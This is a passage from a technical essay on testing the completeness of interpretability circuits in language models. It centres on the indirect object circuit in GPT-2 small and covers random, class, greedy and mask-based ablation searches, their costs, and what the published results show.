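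Some studies nonetheless report averages. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* also tested a circuit in Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic. The mean score over 20 random subsets was 0.06, a more reassuring result than the 0.20 from removing that circuit's Value Fetchers. The paper reports the standard deviation of the random-subset scores, also 0.06, but not their maximum.

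### What class subsets miss

Removing classes avoids most of the problems with random draws, because each $K$ by design meets the two conditions for exposing a substitute. But it tests very few subsets. The indirect object circuit has seven classes, so there are only seven choices of $K$.

Some redundancy is between classes. For example, the Duplicate Token heads and the Induction heads both signal, by different routes, that a name has occurred before. There could be a third route, outside the circuit, that matters only when both classes are removed. If only one class were removed, the other would compensate in both the circuit and the model, and the score would stay small. Only a $K$ that removes both classes would expose the third route.

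Other witness sets may contain only parts of classes. One of the greedy sets that Wang and colleagues list consists of one of the two Negative Name Movers, one of the four Induction heads, and both Previous Token heads. All four listed sets contain heads from at least three classes, and one contains heads from six. A test that removes one class at a time could not have produced any of them. Wang and colleagues could not say what most of the greedy sets had in common.

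Class subsets also depend on accurate labels. If a researcher overlooks that a head in one class can do the work of another class, removing the second class leaves that head in both networks, where it can mask any substitute outside the circuit.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), which follows the circuit for the indirect object task through further training, sets $K$ only to entire classes. This can show whether a class has a substitute outside the circuit, but it doesn't test subsets that mix members of different classes.

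### Better ways to sample

The simplest improvement is to test every small subset. The 26-head circuit has 17,902 subsets of four heads or fewer. At one second each, the rate assumed earlier for the full search, testing them would take about five hours and would have included the four-head greedy set. Testing all subsets of seven heads or fewer would take a little over eleven days and would include every set that Wang and colleagues list.

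*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) shows that exhaustive tests are practical when circuits are small enough. The method retrains a model so that fewer connections carry a chosen task. For 19 of the resulting circuits, each with at most 13 connections, Senthil Kumar tested every subset, 5,952 in all. These tests check minimality, that is, whether a smaller circuit would also do the task, and do not compare $C \setminus K$ with $M \setminus K$. Senthil Kumar also ablated every pair of connections in 48 circuits. Every circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects, so testing components one at a time is not enough to establish completeness.

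A smaller circuit has fewer subsets to search but may leave out more of what the model can use. Senthil Kumar's indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, for example, keeps all three Name Movers but drops three of the eight Backup Name Movers.

Where small subsets are too numerous to try exhaustively, the tester can sample by size: first choose how many heads to remove, then draw a random set of that size. For a circuit of $n$ heads and a $K$ of size $s$, the chance of removing all $k$ interchangeable heads and keeping all $m$ indispensable ones is

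$$\binom{n-k-m}{s-k} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

In the same 18-head circuit without its backups, a random draw might need to remove the three Name Movers and keep all 13 S-Inhibition, Induction, Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads. The probability of this is 1 in 65,536 for a uniform draw, 1 in 816 for a draw of three heads, and 1 in 1,530 for a draw of four. No draw of more than five heads can meet this condition, and a uniform draw removes nine on average.

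Small sizes are not always best. If the four S-Inhibition heads are the only ones the draw has to keep, the best size is around eight, close to what uniform sampling gives. A tester who doesn't know which heads are indispensable should therefore draw an equal number of subsets at each size. Fifty at each size from 1 to 25 makes 1,250 subsets, fewer than the number of pairs and triples in the 26-head circuit.

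The clearest precedents for sampling by size come from other fields. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), which is about dividing credit for an outcome among several causes, picks a set size and then a set of that size. *Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), which is about errors in quantum computers, groups error patterns by the number of faulty locations. When all locations are equally likely to have an error, the simulation draws a pattern by shuffling the locations and taking the first few. This method would work just as well for attention heads.

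A tester can also remove classes in combination. Seven classes have only 128 combinations, including none and all, so testing every one takes about two minutes at one second each. This would catch the imagined third route for the repetition signal, but it would miss sets that include only part of a class.

Under any sampling rule, a study should report the largest score, the $K$ that produced it, and the number of draws at each size. The largest score tends to rise with the number of draws, so it is hard to interpret without that number.

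Circuit researchers already report much of this when they use random subsets for a different purpose, as rival circuits to compare with their own. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a six-head circuit with 200 of the 8,008 possible six-head subsets in a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. The circuit scores 0.953 on a measure of classification quality, and eight of the random subsets do at least as well. The random subsets average 0.869, but their scores range from below 0.65 to above 0.93.

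*Have Faith in Faithfulness* omits a comparison of its circuits with the model under random ablations because the comparison takes a lot of compute and because it is "unclear how to choose sensible random ablations". Sampling by size partly addresses the second problem, but testing a thousand subsets may still take too much compute in a large model. Random sampling also doesn't use a high score at one subset to guide the next draw towards a higher one.

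## Greedy search for damaging subsets

The greedy search that Wang and colleagues used relies on earlier measurements to make later choices. At each step it removes whichever head looks best, and it never restores a removed head.

### The procedure

Wang and colleagues set out the search in an appendix as Algorithm 3:

1. Start with $K$ empty.
2. Draw $k$ heads at random from $C \setminus K$, the circuit heads that are not yet in $K$. These are the candidates for this step.
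3. For each candidate $v$, ablate $v$ along with the heads already in $K$ and measure the effect. Select the candidate with the largest effect.
4. Add the selected head to $K$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $K$ has $N$ heads, then return $K$.

They used $k = 10$ for the full 26-head circuit and $k = 5$ for the 13-head naive circuit, so that the two searches would be about equally random. At the first step, each search considers 38% of the heads in its circuit.

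Drawing candidates at random makes the runs differ. If every remaining head were a candidate, each run would follow the same path except where heads tied. However, a random draw often leaves out the best head. At the first step of a run on the full circuit, each head has a 38% chance of being a candidate, but over ten runs it has a 99% chance of being a first-step candidate at least once.

Wang and colleagues ran the search ten times and, from all the intermediate and final versions of $K$, kept the five with the highest incompleteness scores. The intermediate versions matter because the score can fall as $K$ grows. A run that went on long enough would end at $K = C$, where the score may not reveal a missing backup.

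The paper mentions five sets in its appendix and ten in the caption of the plot, but lists only four in a table. A run only adds heads, so of any two sets from the same run, one contains the other. None of the four listed sets contains another, so they must come from four different runs.

Wang and colleagues don't state $N$, but it must be at least seven because the largest listed set has seven heads. For the naive circuit, it must be less than ten if they followed the procedure exactly, because only four heads would remain at the tenth step, and each step draws five candidates.

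### Two versions of the selection rule

Step 3 leaves open what "effect" means, and Wang and colleagues give two answers. In the main text, they write that they chose heads to maximize the incompleteness score. This is the incompleteness rule:

$$v_{\mathrm{MAX}} = \arg\max_{v \in V} \left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(M \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))\right|$$

Here $V$ is the set of candidates. Line 4 of Algorithm 3, as printed in the November 2022 version, has a different formula, which we can call the printed rule:

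$$v_{\mathrm{MAX}} = \arg\max_{v \in V} \left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right|$$

The printed rule selects the head whose removal changes the circuit's performance the most. It omits the full model $M$, so it can select a head even if removing that head changes the model's performance by the same amount.

The printed rule is probably a mistake. Its formula is the minimality score, which Wang and colleagues use to check that each head in the circuit matters, so they may have copied it into the wrong place. The same version also misprints the minimality score where the main text defines it, leaving a bar unmatched. The paper alone doesn't show which rule they ran. The remaining evidence is their experiment code, which they released in the Easy-Transformer repository of Redwood Research, where they worked.

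The sets Wang and colleagues found are witness sets either way, because they ranked the sets by incompleteness score after the search. The discrepancy affects how directly the search targeted such sets. Under the printed rule, the search would have targeted the heads the circuit needs most, and any large gap between circuit and model would have been a by-product.

The two rules can select different heads in the real circuit. In the minimality data, ablating the Previous Token head 4.11 alone lowers the circuit's logit difference from about 3.1 to 1.75, while ablating the Negative Name Mover 10.7 alone raises it only to 3.27. The printed rule would select 4.11 over 10.7 if both were candidates at the first step. The incompleteness rule would also depend on each ablation's effect on the full model. If removing 4.11 lowered the model's logit difference as much as the circuit's, the gap between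 them would not change, and the rule would give no reason to choose that head.

### Both rules on the four-component model

The four-component model shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The model succeeds if it has $S$ and at least one of $N_1$, $N_2$ and $B$. The circuit $\{S, N_1, N_2\}$ lacks $B$, and its only witness set is $\{N_1, N_2\}$. Suppose first that every remaining head is a candidate at every step.

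Under the incompleteness rule, removing any one of the three heads gives a score of 0, so the search breaks the tie at random. If it picks $N_1$, the second step compares $\{N_1, S\}$, which scores 0, with $\{N_1, N_2\}$, which scores 1, and the search finds the witness set. The same happens if it starts with $N_2$. If it starts with $S$, both networks have already failed and every later score is 0. The search therefore succeeds in two runs out of three.

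If a successful run continues for a third step, it also removes $S$ and the score drops back to 0, so a tester who looked only at the final sets would always miss the witness set.

Under the printed rule, the first step is no longer a tie, because removing $S$ takes the circuit from 1 to 0 while removing $N_1$ or $N_2$ changes nothing. The search therefore always removes $S$ first and never reaches the witness set, however many times the tester repeats it.

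Drawing candidates at random changes these odds. The table gives the chance that one run finds the witness set, even as an intermediate set, with ties broken at random.

| Candidates per step | Incompleteness rule | Printed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| All | 2/3 | 0 |

With one candidate per step, both rules remove heads in random order. Adding candidates improves the incompleteness rule but makes the printed rule worse than random order, because the printed rule preferentially selects the head that the witness set has to keep. With two candidates, the printed rule succeeds only if the first draw leaves out $S$ and a tie at the second step is then broken in its favor.

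Repeating the search helps only if each run has some chance of success. Ten runs with two candidates per step would find the witness set about 84% of the time under the printed rule and almost always under the incompleteness rule. But ten runs with all heads as candidates would still fail under the printed rule.

### Plateaus

Greedy search works well when each removal on the way to a witness set raises the score a little. When several removals in a row leave the score unchanged, the search is on a plateau and has no signal to guide it. Redundancy produces plateaus because removing one of several interchangeable heads has no effect while another remains.

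More redundancy makes the plateau longer. In the 18-head version of the indirect object circuit without its Backup Name Movers, assuming again that heads are all-or-nothing, a witness set has to remove all three Name Movers and keep all four S-Inhibition heads. Every other set scores 0. Under the incompleteness rule, with all heads as candidates, the search chooses heads at random until it has removed two Name Movers and removing the third would raise the score. It reaches that point only if it removes two Name Movers before any S-Inhibition head, which has a probability of $\tfrac{3}{7} \times \tfrac{2}{6} = \tfrac{1}{7}$.

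One such run scores 171 subsets if it continues until it has removed all 18 heads. If the tester instead scored 171 subsets drawn uniformly at random, at least one would be a witness set about 74% of the time. Greedy search is therefore much worse than random sampling on a perfectly flat plateau.

Real heads are less extreme. Removing one Name Mover may already open a small gap between circuit and model, and the search can then remove more heads to widen it. That would explain why greedy search found scores of up to 3.09 in the real circuit, while random draws found only small ones.

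One way to make plateaus less of an obstacle is to break ties in favour of the set that leaves the full model performing best. In the four-component model, removing $S$ leaves the full model at 0, while removing $N_1$ or $N_2$ leaves it at 1, so the search would start with $N_1$ or $N_2$ and find the witness set in every run. This tie-break favours witness sets where the model outperforms the circuit, so a tester looking for sets where the circuit outperforms the model would need a different one.

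The search can also begin by testing heads in pairs. The 26-head circuit has 325 pairs, and starting from the best one would get the search past any plateau that is one removal long. If three heads were interchangeable, the search would have to test all 2,600 triples.

### Circuits found by greedy deletion

Many automated methods also find circuits by greedy search, but in the opposite direction. They start from the full model and delete each component whose removal barely changes task performance. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, this approach risks leaving out backup components.

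In the four-component model, greedy deletion might first remove $B$ because the model still succeeds without it. It would then remove $N_2$ for the same reason and stop at $\{S, N_1\}$, because removing either of those makes the model fail.

This circuit is less complete than $\{S, N_1, N_2\}$ but much easier to expose. Removing $N_1$ makes the circuit fail, while the full model still works using $N_2$ or $B$, so the first step of a greedy search finds a score of 1. The deletion method has removed the redundancy that creates plateaus. If every head in a circuit is individually essential to it, any head that the full model can do without is a witness set on its own, and the tester needs only one ablation per head to check. Plateaus are a problem for circuits like the one Wang and colleagues built by hand, which contain some of the model's redundancy but perhaps not all of it.

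*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that repeating greedy deletion passes until no single component can be deleted gives a circuit in which every component is essential, and that the number of tests grows at most with the square of the model's size. A single pass may leave unnecessary components, because deleting a later component can make an earlier one unnecessary.

Repeated passes can also get stuck. In one example from the same paper, a toy network combines its components by exclusive-or, an operation in which two equal inputs cancel. Removing any one component from a circuit of three breaks it, so a search that deletes one component at a time stops at three, even though removing the two that cancel would leave a single component that does the whole task.

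### What the search costs

Wang and colleagues don't give the number of steps per run. Assuming ten, with ten runs and ten candidates per step, the greedy search scores 1,000 subsets under the incompleteness rule. Each subset needs one evaluation of the circuit and one of the model, making 2,000 in all. An exhaustive search of the 26-head circuit needs $2 \times 2^{26}$ evaluations, or about 134 million. At one second per subset, the greedy search takes about 17 minutes and the exhaustive search about two years.

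The greedy search repeats some of its work. The first steps of the ten runs score 100 candidates in total, but the circuit has only 26 heads, so at least 74 of those scores are duplicates. A tester who stored the scores could use the time saved for more runs.

A hundred machines at the same speed could finish the two-year exhaustive search in about eight days, because each subset can be scored independently. The 13-head naive circuit has only 8,192 subsets, which one machine could score in under two and a half hours, so a tester could get an exact answer without the greedy search.

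### A lower bound on the worst case

A greedy search that finds a score of 3.09 shows that the circuit's worst score is at least 3.09. The worst score could be higher, because the search tested at most about a thousand of the 67 million subsets, and some of its early choices may have kept it from reaching higher-scoring ones.

Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best score for a set of the same size if the score meets two conditions. The score must never fall as the set grows, and adding an element to a set must raise the score no more than adding it to any of that set's subsets.

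In the four-component model, the incompleteness score violates both conditions because it rises only at the second removal and falls again at the third. The guarantee therefore does not apply, and a modest score from greedy search does not limit how high the worst score could be.

Testers estimate $F$ from a finite sample of sentences, so each score includes some random error. A search that picks the largest of many scores tends to pick those with positive errors, which makes the estimated lower bound too high on average. To correct this, testers can recompute the score of the selected $K$ on new sentences and report that figure.

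### How hard the problem is in theory

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) give reasons to doubt that any algorithm can find the worst subset in the general case without trying them all. They proved how hard it is to answer various questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component.

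One of their problems is to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the network's output on a given input. They prove that this is NP-complete. A proposed set is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem stays hard even if the network is shallow or the set must be small. The approximation methods they considered, including algorithms that give the right answer with high probability, do not remove the difficulty either.

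The problem closest to the completeness test is circuit robustness. Given a set of neurons $H$, an input and a number $k$, the task is to decide whether the network's output stays the same no matter which subset of at most $k$ neurons is removed from $H$. Both robustness and completeness are claims about every subset, but only robustness compares the damaged network with the intact one.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a circuit is robust on a single input is coNP-complete. If the circuit is not robust, a subset whose removal changes the output proves it, and this proof is quick to check. There is in general no comparably short proof that a circuit is robust, assuming NP ≠ coNP, as is widely believed. The completeness test has the same asymmetry.

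More encouragingly, they also show that circuit robustness is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of $H$. The running time may grow very quickly with the size of $H$, but it grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Trying every subset of $H$ already achieves this.

For completeness too, the number of subsets depends only on the size of the circuit, and the size of the model affects only how much compute each evaluation takes. A 13-head circuit has 8,192 subsets whether it comes from GPT-2 small or from a model a thousand times larger.

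These theorems don't cover the completeness test itself, and they describe the hardest possible networks, which trained networks may not resemble. Adolfi and colleagues say real networks might have structure that makes the search easy, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

They also see a practical use for the NP-complete problems. A tester can translate them into satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, and existing solvers for it often work well. But for a language model, the formula for even one ablated run would be enormous.

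The search is hard in a transformer only because there are so many subsets, since testing any one of them takes little compute. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that in recurrent networks, where signals loop back as they do in brains, even simulating the circuit is PSPACE-hard. That makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder.

### Searching with trained masks

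A tester can search for subsets with gradient descent instead of testing them one by one. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) did this in *Circuit Compositions* to find circuits in a model trained to edit strings of symbols. They gave each component a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 the component keeps its own output, at 0 an ablation value replaces it, and in between the network uses a blend of the two.

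Each mask value is $\sigma(\beta s)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth function rising from 0 to 1, $s$ is a number that training adjusts, and $\beta$ controls how steep the rise is. Training rewards masks that reproduce the full model's predictions with few components. $\beta$ increases during training, which pushes the values towards 0 or 1 until the mask simply selects components. When Mondorf and colleagues tried the method on four networks whose circuits they knew in advance, it recovered every neuron. Their training objective did not include completeness.

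The same technique could search for $K$. The tester would put masks on the circuit's heads, apply them to both the circuit and the full model, and train them to make the gap as large as possible. Heads whose masks ended at 0 would form $K$. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes another circuit search method that works with any performance metric, so it might also be adapted to find $K$.

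The four-component model suggests why masks could cope better with plateaus. Let $s$, $n_1$ and $n_2$ now be the mask values of $S$, $N_1$ and $N_2$, and suppose that performance varies smoothly with them, so that the circuit scores $s\,(1 - (1-n_1)(1-n_2))$. The full model still has $B$ and scores $s$. The gap is

$$s\,(1 - n_1)(1 - n_2).$$

If all three masks start at ½, the gap is 1/8, the same as the chance that a uniform random subset is the witness set. The gradient is $+\tfrac14$ for $s$ and $-\tfrac14$ for each of $n_1$ and $n_2$. Training therefore keeps $S$ and removes $N_1$ and $N_2$, which gives the witness set.

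However, if all the masks start at 1, with nothing removed, the gap and all three gradients are 0, so the search is stuck on the same plateau as greedy search. If they start at ½, $N_2$ is already partly removed, so the gradient for $N_1$ reflects the benefit of removing it.

A real transformer may not respond smoothly to partial ablation. Keeping half of a head's output may push later layers into a state that no full ablation produces, so training the masks could find a gap that disappears once they are set to 0 or 1. The tester would have to ablate the selected heads completely and measure the incompleteness score again before calling the result a witness set.

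## What the searches found in the indirect object circuit

The greedy search found subsets of the 26-head circuit with incompleteness scores as high as 3.09. At worst, the circuit and the model differed by 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues had found only small scores for random subsets and class subsets.

The circuit running alone also keeps 87% of the model's performance (3.10 out of 3.56), which counts in its favour. This is a separate measurement from the worst gap, and it appears to be a coincidence that the two numbers are almost the same.

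### Reading the plot

Wang and colleagues plotted the damaged circuit's logit difference on the x-axis and the damaged model's on the y-axis. A point's vertical distance from the line $y = x$ is its incompleteness score.

If a point is above the line, the model performs better than the circuit when $K$ is removed from both, so the circuit is probably missing something helpful. If the circuit performs better, the point is below the line and the circuit is probably missing something that hurts performance. With nothing removed, the point is at about (3.10, 3.56), which is 0.46 above the line.

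A point near the line suggests that the circuit is complete only if it is also well away from the origin, where neither network can still do the task. The data that Wang and colleagues published for their minimality test include the circuit's logit difference after removing each of six of the seven classes separately, which gives the horizontal position of six points in the plot.

| Class removed from the circuit | Logit difference that remains |
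|---|---|
| Negative Name Mover | 4.07 |
| Name Mover | 2.11 |
| Previous Token | 1.31 |
| Induction | 0.97 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.60 |
| S-Inhibition | 0.24 |

If "small" means no more than the 0.46 they accept as faithful, the full model without its S-Inhibition heads scores at most 0.70. Both networks can then barely perform the task, so that point is close to the origin and is of little use for finding missing heads. The points for the Duplicate Token and Induction heads have the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the six, the Name Mover point is the most useful for finding missing backups, because the circuit still performs the task fairly well and the model has known substitutes for the removed heads.

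### The Name Mover gap

The published figures suggest that the Name Mover score is not small. Without its three Name Movers, the circuit scores 2.11. When Wang and colleagues ablated the same three heads in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.38. The incompleteness score would then be

$$|2.11 - 3.38| = 1.27,$$

which is 36% of the model's performance and nearly three times the faithfulness gap.

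The subtraction is valid only if both figures come from the same kind of ablation. They probably do, since the paper uses "knockout" for both and defines it as mean ablation over the three-name sentences. But the team may have ablated the heads at different positions in the two experiments, or measured them on different samples of sentences. If the arithmetic is right, the Name Mover point in the plot should be at about (2.11, 3.38), well above the line. The paper doesn't list the coordinates of the plotted points, and the team describes every class score as small. Either they considered a gap of this size small, or one of the two figures comes from a different set-up.

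The published figures for the intact circuit's score are also inconsistent. The faithfulness gap of 0.46 implies a score of 3.10, but the minimality data give 2.62 before any head is removed. If the lower score is correct, the faithfulness gap is 0.94, or 26% of the model's performance instead of 13%. The Name Mover gap is 1.27 either way, but the faithfulness gap, which is present before any head is removed, would make up more of it.

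Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the greedy search. The closest thing to a replication comes from Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, who developed a method for finding backup heads and tested it on this circuit. They used a single $K$, the three Name Movers, and compared how much the model and the circuit each lose when $K$ is removed:

$$\left|\,[F(M) - F(M \setminus K)] - [F(C) - F(C \setminus K)]\,\right|.$$

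The documented circuit scored 0.30, and a version without the backup heads scored 0.47. These scores come from comparing drops, which leaves out any gap that existed before the ablation, so 0.30 is not an incompleteness score and doesn't contradict 1.27.

Calculated from the 2022 figures, the same quantity is 0.81 if the intact circuit scores 3.10 and 0.33 if it scores 2.62. The second value is close to 0.30, which is weak evidence for the 2.62 score. The agreement could be a coincidence, because Gong and colleagues tested different sentences, on which the intact model's logit difference was only 2.57.

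They also tried to close the gap with other heads. Starting from the version without backups, they added the eight heads that their method ranked highest, of which only about four were documented Backup Name Movers. The score fell from 0.47 to 0.24, slightly better than the documented circuit. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50. A simpler ranking, which picked heads with large effects once the Name Movers were removed, lowered the score to 0.18, although only about one of its eight heads was a documented backup. A low score therefore doesn't show that the added heads are the ones that compensate when the Name Movers are removed.

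### The naive circuit

Wang and colleagues ran the same searches on the naive circuit. Its 13 heads are the three Name Movers, the four S-Inhibition heads, both Previous Token heads, two Induction heads and two Duplicate Token heads.

Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the naive circuit is incomplete. After many of these removals, the full model scored much higher than the naive circuit, so the points lie far above the line of equal scores. This is expected for the class subsets, because removing the Name Movers leaves the naive circuit with no heads that copy a name to the output, while the full model still has its backup heads.

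The team reports that the greedy search then found similarly large scores in both circuits, but doesn't state the naive circuit's maximum.

Which circuit is better depends on the test. The naive circuit is more faithful, with a gap of 0.1 against 0.46 for the full circuit. The full circuit does better on random and class subsets, and the two tie on the greedy search.

The two circuits could be incomplete to different degrees despite the tie. The gap is about as large as it can get once the circuit fails at the task while the model still performs it. This can happen whether a circuit lacks one vital substitute or half of the known heads. (The limit is not strict, because ablation can push a logit difference below zero, and removing the Negative Name Movers can raise it above 3.56.) Both maxima are also only lower bounds, from searches that covered very different shares of the possible subsets.

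The greedy search is therefore the strongest of the three for refuting a claim of completeness, but it is a poor tool for ranking circuits that have already failed. A better way to rank them would be to report how common large scores are, for example the share of 1,000 random subsets of a fixed size with a score above 1.

### The four published sets

Wang and colleagues list four of the sets that the greedy search found in the full circuit. They don't give a score for each one, so it is unclear which, if any, reached 3.09.

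| Class | Four-head set | Five-head set | Six-head set | Seven-head set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | – | 9.6, 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7 | – | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Backup Name Mover | – | – | – | 11.2 |
| S-Inhibition | – | – | 8.6 | – |
| Induction | 5.5 | 5.5, 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Duplicate Token | – | – | – | 3.0 |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2.2 | 4.11 | 2.2 |

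The team found such sets hard to interpret because they mix heads from several classes, and left them for future work.

Every set in the table contains at least one Induction head and at least one Previous Token head. Four sets of these sizes drawn uniformly at random from the 26 heads would all have this property about 0.2% of the time.

That figure exaggerates how surprising the pattern is, because the hypothesis came after the data. The seven classes form 21 pairs, and nine of those are at least as unlikely as this one to turn up in all four sets. The chance that at least one of the nine would do so is about 1%, and other kinds of pattern could also have been noticed. The four sets are also closer to one observation than to four independent ones, because every run followed the same scores and the team kept only the highest-scoring sets. If they used one fixed sample of sentences, any error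 in the scores would also have pulled every run in the same direction.

Still, the pairing of Induction and Previous Token heads makes sense mechanically, because together they form one of the circuit's two routes for detecting the repeated name. Three of the four sets leave the other route, through the Duplicate Token heads, untouched. A follow-up experiment could ablate one Induction head and one Previous Token head together. There are only eight such pairs, and testing them would show whether a pair alone produces a gap or whether the other heads in each set are needed too.

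The four-head set is the most informative. It contains both Previous Token heads, which make up a whole class, and the team reported that removing a whole class gave a small score. Adding heads 5.5 and 10.7 produced one of the largest scores the search found. Head 5.5 reads what the Previous Token heads write, and 10.7 lowers the logit of whichever name it attends to, so neither is a substitute for them. Ablating each of the two separately, together with the Previous Token heads, would require testing only two more subsets.

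Head 5.8 is in three of the four sets, although it matters little to the circuit. In the minimality data, removing it lowers the circuit's logit difference from 4.07 to 3.83 when the Negative Name Movers have already been removed. The rule printed in the appendix selects the head whose removal changes the circuit most, so it would be unlikely to pick 5.8 this often. The main text describes a search that maximizes the gap between circuit and model, which would explain the result more easily. This is only weak evidence that the search followed the main text, since the effect of removing a head depends on which others have already been removed.

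### Stricter tests of the same circuit

One of the circuit's discoverers later tested it with causal scrubbing, a Redwood Research method that replaces every activation a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with an activation from another input. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not drop. The discoverers came to consider this a more robust way to validate circuits than the criteria in their paper.

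In the first experiment, the hypothesis allowed information to pass through any MLP but only through the attention heads in the circuit. It also specified which position each head works at, and whether a signal reaches a head through its queries, keys or values. A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. The scrubbed model's average logit difference was 1.85, about 50% of the original, with a standard deviation of 2.13. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the wrong name would have the higher logit on about one sentence in five, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the intact model.

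The second experiment removed most of the paths through MLPs and kept only the direct interactions between heads in the circuit. The average fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original. Much of what the circuit does therefore seems to depend on the MLPs between its heads, which the completeness test never ablates.

Scrubbing is a harsher test than the mean ablation that produced the 87% figure, for at least two reasons. It tests the individual connections in the circuit diagram, and it inserts activations from real sentences where the original test used averages. Testing individual connections doesn't explain the lower scores by itself, because the circuit's median score went up when Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections with means. So it is hard to say how much of the missing 50% comes from omitted components and how much from the replacement activations.

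Li and Janson report that, for several ablation methods, circuits they found by optimization had 84–85% lower loss on this task than the hand-built circuit, despite using fewer connections. A circuit therefore does not need more connections than the hand-built one to match the model more closely. The comparison favours the optimized circuits, though, because they were trained on the same measure used to compare them.

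### Sentences the model gets wrong

GPT-2 small picks the wrong name in fewer than 1% of the task's sentences. These mistakes barely affect an average, so a circuit can have a good faithfulness score without reproducing any of them. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 sentences, of which the model got 884 wrong, and compared the circuit's choice of name with the model's. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the other 84.8% of the model's mistakes, the circuit chose the correct name.

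Under resample ablation the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on the correct sentences dropped to 91.2%. Some of the improvement in reproducing errors probably comes from the circuit making more mistakes overall. Three automatically found circuits also missed most of the errors under mean ablation, and the best reproduced 41.7%.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing components by adding heads to the published circuit, which the completeness test does not do. They selected 63 additions from 3,574 candidates, each a head at a particular position. On 26,000 new sentences, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 errors, up from 14.2% for the published circuit. Random extensions of a similar make-up reproduced between 17% and 41%, so adding heads helps a little, but the choice of heads matters much more.

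The gain from extending the circuit is smaller when counted in sentences. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but stopped agreeing with the model on 106 sentences that the model had answered correctly, a net gain of 31 sentences out of 26,000. This result is better evidence that the omitted heads cause particular mistakes than that the extended circuit is better overall.

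Two causes accounted for many of the recovered errors. One was the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with the corresponding information from a sentence about a "snack", the circuit switched back to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. If they held the S-Inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through heads that were already in the circuit. The circuit's discoverers had suspected that components outside it might take meaning into account, for example that a dog is a plausible recipient if the gift is a bone.

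The other cause was early processing of the correct name. At the position of the indirect object, the extension added back the first-layer heads 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10. These heads change how the later Name Movers find that name. Copying the resulting change into the published circuit reproduced the model's wrong answer in 35 of the 137 cases. The published circuit already includes heads 0.1 and 0.10 as Duplicate Token heads, but only at the second occurrence of the subject's name.

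These omissions have an effect when the circuit is intact, so they are completeness failures at $K = \varnothing$, which averaging over sentences hides.

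## What a large score can mean

A large incompleteness score shows that something outside the circuit changes performance once $K$ is ablated, but it does not identify the cause. The circuit may lack a second mechanism that is always active, or a backup head that becomes active only after the ablation. The ablation may have pushed the two networks into unusual states where they differ for reasons unrelated to the task. Or the circuit may contain a harmful component but lack whatever offsets it in the full model. These problems need different fixes, and it is debatable whether a circuit that lacks only a backup head needs fixing at all.

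### A parallel mechanism left out

Most automatic circuit searches tend to drop parallel mechanisms. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain this by treating a circuit as a combination of three kinds of logic gate. In each gate, two or more components send outputs to one receiver. The receiver of an AND gate works only if every sender is present, while the receiver of an OR gate needs only one. In an ADDER gate, the senders' contributions add up.

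A one-layer toy transformer with two heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$, can implement each gate. An activation function $m$ turns the sum $x$ of the heads' outputs into the model's output. For the AND and OR gates, each head outputs a constant 1, with $m(x) = \max(0, x-1)$ for AND and $m(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ for OR. For the ADDER gate, $A_1$ still outputs 1, but $A_2$ outputs 1.5 and $m(x) = \max(0,x)$.

A search can test each head in two directions. Noising starts from the intact run, ablates one head and checks whether the output changes. This is what "ablation" has meant so far. Denoising starts from a run in which every head has its ablated value, then restores one head's normal output. The toy model gives these outputs:

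| Gate | Both heads on | Ablate $A_1$ | Ablate $A_2$ | Both heads off | Restore $A_1$ | Restore $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the OR gate, ablating either head alone changes nothing, because the other head is enough. Greedy deletion leaves each unneeded head ablated as it goes, so it keeps only one of the two, and the search order determines which. Denoising recovers both heads, since restoring either one takes the output from 0 to 1. In the AND gate, noising finds both heads and denoising finds at most one.

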